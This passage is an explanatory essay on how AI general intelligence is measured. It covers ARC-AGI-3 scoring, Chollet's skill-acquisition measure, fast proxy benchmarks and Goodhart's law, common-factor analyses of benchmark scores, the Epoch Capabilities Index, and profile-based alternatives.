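The same six models took the top six places on all three machines, but some closely ranked models swapped places. Haiku 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Qwen3-14B and behind it on Phi-4. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each machine approved a different and fairly small set of items. All three machines were language models trained on human text, so their measures of simplicity were similar.

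In the new C-test, the model's answers still do not change the sequence. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI games

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, proposed a rival measure in 2019. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Fast learners also score higher on universal intelligence, since they start collecting reward sooner, but an agent that knows what to do from the start gets full credit.

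Chollet's approach suits language models well, because developers can raise a model's skill by adding training data. But a tester has to know what a system learned beforehand. The ARC-AGI tests handle this by making prior knowledge as equal among test-takers and as unhelpful as possible. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers also, in effect, used compression to check for novelty. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions together.

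The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out both the rules and the goal. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above the human score. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000 to produce. The model may have been fairly efficient in moves, but its computing was expensive. ARC Prize sensibly publishes the cost alongside the score, but combining them into a single measure of efficiency would require deciding how many dollars of computing a saved move is worth.

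Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished it. So the report's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one. An ordinary person who attempted all of them might fail several. They would also lose marks on others for taking more moves than the benchmark's human figure, which comes from the better half of those who finished. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% could be above or below that person's score.

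Scores have risen fast. In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special set-up. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, the winning contest score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

Part of the rise comes from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that history grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. A related theoretical paper, *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), argues that a claim about how well software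 performs is subjective unless it also specifies what interprets the software.

Letting a model keep its notes seems fair, since human players remember what they have tried. That reason doesn't apply to software written for particular games. The technical report describes one such program, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but on the public games, which the benchmark's designers say are easier and not a valid measure of progress.

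Developers can also train on imitations of a benchmark's tasks. While solving an earlier ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what that was. The designers take this as strong evidence that its training included ARC material, and they suspect that other leading models were trained on similar puzzles. After such training, a high score reflects skill gained from extensive experience, which Chollet's measure is supposed to discount. New private games reduce the problem only until developers can generate close enough imitations of them.

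### Prediction plus the ability to benefit

Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence*, published in January 2026, compares six definitions using four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good scientific definition should be similar to the everyday idea, exact, simple and fruitful (it should lead to new laws and predictions). Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as how fast someone runs 100 metres, which might be exact and simple but has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

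The six candidates are IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Chen finds that prediction explains a great deal and is practical to test, but does not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. The paper therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, in which intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

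Suppose two shop managers both predict a 90% chance of rain, and only one orders umbrellas. Their log loss is the same, but Chen's definition ranks the manager who ordered umbrellas higher. Two shops may also both lose money, one because its manager predicts badly and the other because its manager doesn't act on good predictions. Chen's definition separates these failures, which a single total would combine.

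Legg and Hutter could reply that the reward already includes the value of good predictions, so scoring accuracy separately counts that value twice. Chen's version has an advantage when an agent profits by luck, like the player who refused the thirteenth note, because evaluators could see from its predictions that it had not foreseen the danger. But turning the hypothesis into one number requires deciding how to weigh accuracy against benefit. If one manager predicts slightly better and the other earns slightly more, the definition alone does not determine which is more intelligent.

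## How the measures agree and how speed is traded for validity

Choosing a criterion means weighing how well it reflects general intelligence against the time and money it takes to get a score. This table omits universal intelligence because nobody can calculate it exactly.

| Criterion | What is counted | Time to one score | Main cost | Human mark | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
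| Survival and reproduction | surviving descendants or working copies | hours for a copying test, generations for fitness | isolated computers, or waiting | none: people cannot copy themselves | a computer worm | a capable model on guarded servers |
| Graded paid work | share of jobs done to a professional standard | days to weeks | skilled human judges | the professional who did each job | a system that can finish a packaged job but not discuss it with a client | nearly any single person |
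| Earnings | profit or final balance | months to a year, less in a simulation | starting money and time | no matched human trial | a lucky gambler | most adults |
| Compression | bytes in the compressed file and the program | hours to days | computing time | none: people cannot take the test | a compressor that cannot answer a question | every large language model |
| Text prediction | average log loss | minutes to hours | text the model has not seen | about 1.3 bits per character | GPT-2-small | most people |
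| Forecasting | Brier score or log loss on real events | 50 days to several months | waiting for outcomes | median forecast of the public or of superforecasters | a program that copies market prices | most people, at the superforecaster standard |

Slower measures are not necessarily more valid. Reproduction takes the longest to measure, yet bacteria score higher on it than people. Long trials are useful because early mistakes have time to cause later ones, as they did in the simulated vending business.

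### Why developers use fast tests

A company training a model makes many small decisions about data, design and training methods, and it needs to know quickly whether each one helped. A year-long business trial would finish after the company had already replaced the model. Companies therefore rely on proxies such as text loss, short benchmarks and automated judges.

Using a fast proxy is often the right choice even when it is clearly less accurate. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model, and has time to run either a fast test on all of them or a perfectly accurate slow trial on five. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of the five in the slow trial is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer of 100 on the fast test is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on that test. If the test has a correlation of 0.8 with ability, the top scorer's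 ability is on average 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0, standard deviations above the mean. The developer therefore gets a better model on average by using the fast test, and would still do so, narrowly, if the correlation were only 0.5.

The multiplication by 0.8 is a selection effect. A high score comes partly from ability and partly from other things, such as luck or familiarity with the format, so picking the highest scorers selects for both. With a correlation of 0.8, systems that score two standard deviations above average on the proxy are on average only 1.6 above average on the target, though about one in four is at least two above. This hardly matters to a developer who wants the best of 100 candidates, but it matters a great deal if the developer announces that the winner has reached a particular level.

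### Training for the test

The selection effect occurs even if nobody tries to influence the score, but the correlation itself can weaken when people do. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something.

In the example, ability accounts for 64% of the variance in test scores (0.8 squared), and skills specific to the test account for the other 36%. If some developers train hard for the test and others don't, and this doubles the spread of the test-specific part, its variance rises from 0.36 to 1.44 while the variance due to ability stays at 0.64. The correlation between test scores and ability then falls from 0.8 to 0.8/√2.08, or about 0.55. A system that scores two standard deviations above the mean on the test would, on average, be only about 1.1 above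 the mean in ability.

If every developer trained for the test equally, the ranking would stay the same, but all the scores would be too high and a pass mark could become meaningless. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index showed this pattern. It ranked models almost as people did but passed more than twice as much of the newest models' work as people did.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it overestimates some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. It has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so those models may be further behind closed ones than their scores suggest.

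Evaluators can keep test questions secret, replace them often and periodically check the fast test against a slow one. This gets harder as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't separate them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

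### Do AI scores share a common factor?

One test can stand in for many others if the abilities they measure rise and fall together, as Spearman found in people. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. With five benchmarks, the first component explains 20% of the variance if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 90% if every pair has a correlation of 0.875.

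In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data to compare, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. In human test batteries, it typically explains 40 to 60%.

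The common factor was weaker among more recent models, on a set of four benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

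Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These did especially well on hard mathematics and science questions, while models that had mainly grown larger did well at recalling facts. This explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer accepts. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. By then the leading models were also scoring close to full marks on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between their scores on those tests were mostly noise.

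Larger samples give lower figures than 90%. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "achievement" instead of intelligence because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to solve new problems. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained about half the variance in a more diverse collection of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. Every benchmark had a positive weight on that component.

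Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that include both will agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.8 with ability across models from several years. A buyer choosing between this month's models may be comparing models that vary only a quarter as much in ability. If the test is as noisy as before, its correlation with ability among those models is about 0.32.

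Noise also affects leaderboard averages. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from one public leaderboard. They argue that it was unclear which differences in rank were real because nobody had measured the noise in such scores.

### One ability or many purchases

A common factor has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability underlies performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

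If the deep explanation is right, a fast proxy such as a mathematics test should remain a fair guide to other work, but if the contingent one is right, the test is a fair guide to a company's models only while that company keeps spending on both mathematics and the other work.

Epoch AI's second component is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer over many steps, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only borderline statistically significant, and developers' priorities have since changed.

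### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains much of the variation, an evaluator can reasonably try to summarise a model in one number. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main difficulty is that different models have scores on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the original method, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 show how the models compare. That comparison then shows how hard benchmark 3 is relative to benchmark 1. Fitting all the scores together extends these comparisons to models with no benchmark in common.

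The formula comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

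Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. It reports that the highest score rose by 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

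Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than performance on the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues used it to predict models' time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data to compare explained a median of 62%, and a few predicted worse than a constant guess. A weakness in one test matters less when there are dozens, so combining several is usually better for an evaluator who needs a fast proxy. But the range of the models' release dates probably raised all of these figures, and the tasks used to measure time horizons are themselves much like benchmarks.

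### What a point on the index means

The numbers 130 and 150 are conventions, and Epoch AI calls absolute values on the index meaningless by themselves. But it says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This comes from the formula's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Stretching the top half of the scale and bending the curves to match would change the spacing between models but leave the ranking and the accuracy of the predictions the same.

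The same AI progress can look steady or explosive depending on the unit. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the index means the length of task a model can complete grows nearly sevenfold each year. Neither measure shows whether general intelligence is growing steadily or explosively, because nobody has a unit of intelligence to compare them with.

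Epoch AI also refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a score of 166, three points below the November figure. By then, Epoch AI had revised its statistical method, which changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. New test results may account for the rest of the difference.

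A more serious objection is that people choose benchmarks to suit the models. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, meaning that the best models do not get nearly everything right. These rules are sensible for ranking current models, but a test that every model fails completely can't rank them, so benchmark designers have little reason to build one, and abilities that models lack altogether tend to go unmeasured. Krakauer adds that designers know what models can do when they write the tests, and that developers then train with those tests in mind. Both problems are less severe for psychologists who study people.

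The formula also fails when the comparison includes people. It gives a test-taker with higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games members of the public could finish. Most of those people would have done far worse than the model on graduate-level science questions. The formula cannot produce both results with one value of C for the model and one for each person, so an index fitted to language models isn't suited to ranking people alongside them.

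### Theorems and freelance projects

Models of the same generation can also perform very differently on different measures. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling solved open problems about black holes. Few of the freelancers who did the projects in the Remote Labor Index could have made any progress on the black hole problems, yet Fable 5.2 completed only 41.3% of those projects, the best result at the time.

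Part of the explanation is that the two achievements are scored differently. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failures, especially if a computer program can check each attempt. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. A client, however, judges the one finished animation they receive. A score based on a system's best result measures what it can achieve occasionally, while an automation rate measures how reliably it succeeds, and a system can do much better on one than the other.

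The rest of the gap is probably a real difference in ability. Many freelance projects require a worker to look at or listen to the product and notice what is wrong with it, while writing a proof does not. Both results are therefore good evidence about the system, and averaging them would hide the difference.

Smaller disagreements appear when the same models take several tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at the top of the index in October 2026. The two were also almost level on the Remote Labor Index, at about 21%, but GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated vending business with about two-thirds more money than Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by five points on the index, which equals about four months of progress at the recent rate, yet it completed twice as many freelance projects as Astra.

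There is least evidence of agreement between the measures that differ most. The program that led the enwik9 ranking in March 2026 cannot run a shop, and a large language model would fail under the ranking's rule on program size. So few systems could take both tests that nobody can calculate a useful correlation between compression of that file and profit. The strong correlations that researchers have found, including −0.93 between text loss and benchmark scores, are between measures that are cheap to run on language models. They do not show that the same models would rank in the same order after a year of running a real business.

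### A single number or a profile

*A Definition of AGI* tests ten abilities rather than relying on any one criterion: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. A system scores 100% if it matches a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

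Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because a system can make up for a complete lack of one ability by being strong in others. In people, Fourati argues, the abilities depend on one another, and a poor working memory limits reasoning. The paper replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the s values are scores on the n abilities and p determines how heavily a weak one counts. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, these are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's final score averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

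| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final score | 7% | 24% |

The concern is reasonable, since an assistant that forgets everything overnight can't do many jobs, however much it knows. But the final score depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how to treat a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces any zero with one millionth. Using one thousandth would have doubled the result to about 32%, and using one billionth would have halved it to about 8%.

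Penalising unevenness can also give capable people low scores. A deaf person with full marks in nine abilities and zero for auditory processing has an ordinary average of 90%, but a geometric mean of 25% under Fourati's rule and a harmonic mean near zero. A missing ability may also limit a machine less than it would a person. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that developers can sometimes supply the memory a model lacks.

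As evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to its 24% than to 58%. Percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence, and the paper makes such comparisons for only two models.

The simplest alternative is to publish the ten scores without combining them. Employers can then judge a system on the abilities a job needs, such as auditory processing for interpreting, and ignore the rest. This profile of scores also shows where a system is likely to fail. But profiles often can't rank two systems. If one is better at mathematics and the other at vision, readers have to decide how much each ability counts before they can say which system is more intelligent.

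Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend measuring breadth directly, as performance across many tasks. They argue that this doesn't require assuming that one hidden ability called intelligence produces the results, or that a fixed set of tasks will always represent it. They add that an average score is not enough. If two systems each complete half of a set of tasks, but one fails only the hardest and the other fails easy ones unpredictably, the first is much easier to trust. An evaluator should therefore report how success changes with difficulty.

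This is a good reason to publish more than an average, but someone still has to choose the tasks, because Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Their evidence against intelligence tests is also mixed. They show that models with higher scores on ARC puzzles do not always rank higher on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. But those votes may reflect tone and presentation as well as ability, as judges' verdicts did in the Turing test.

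For many purposes, the sensible compromise is to report an overall score with a few component scores. Lee's scores for GPT-6 Astra include 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. A company choosing an AI to write software would pick the wrong model if it looked only at the overall scores.

### Past human likeness

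All of these proposals for scoring AI still measure progress against what people can do. "The next Turing tests", an article in *Science* in August 2026, argues for abandoning that comparison. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the new C-test, wrote it with six colleagues. One of the seven belongs to CHIA, an institute at Cambridge. CHIA's summary, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), describes three standpoints to adopt instead of asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a person.

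An evaluator assessing "diversity" asks whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. This extends the case for profiles by treating the best profile for a warehouse robot as different from the best one for a legal assistant, and neither as a stage on the way to human intelligence. "Partnership" concerns whether working with the AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent on it. "Systemicity" concerns the effects on society, including on people who never use the system.

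Judging AIs as partners could reverse a ranking based on ability alone. Suppose one AI tutor solves every problem for its students, and another solves fewer but makes its students explain their reasoning. The first would score higher on every criterion in the table. But if the first tutor's students did worse in an exam without help, the second would be the better partner, which a measure of the AI's own ability could not show.

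The proposal gives up on measuring general intelligence on a single scale, so it doesn't try to determine which system is most intelligent. It is more useful to a school or a hospital deciding what to adopt. It also makes the problem of speed worse, because finding out whether an AI tutor weakens students' skills means following them for months or years, and effects on a whole society take even longer to measure. The company that makes the tutor can measure the tutor's text loss in minutes.
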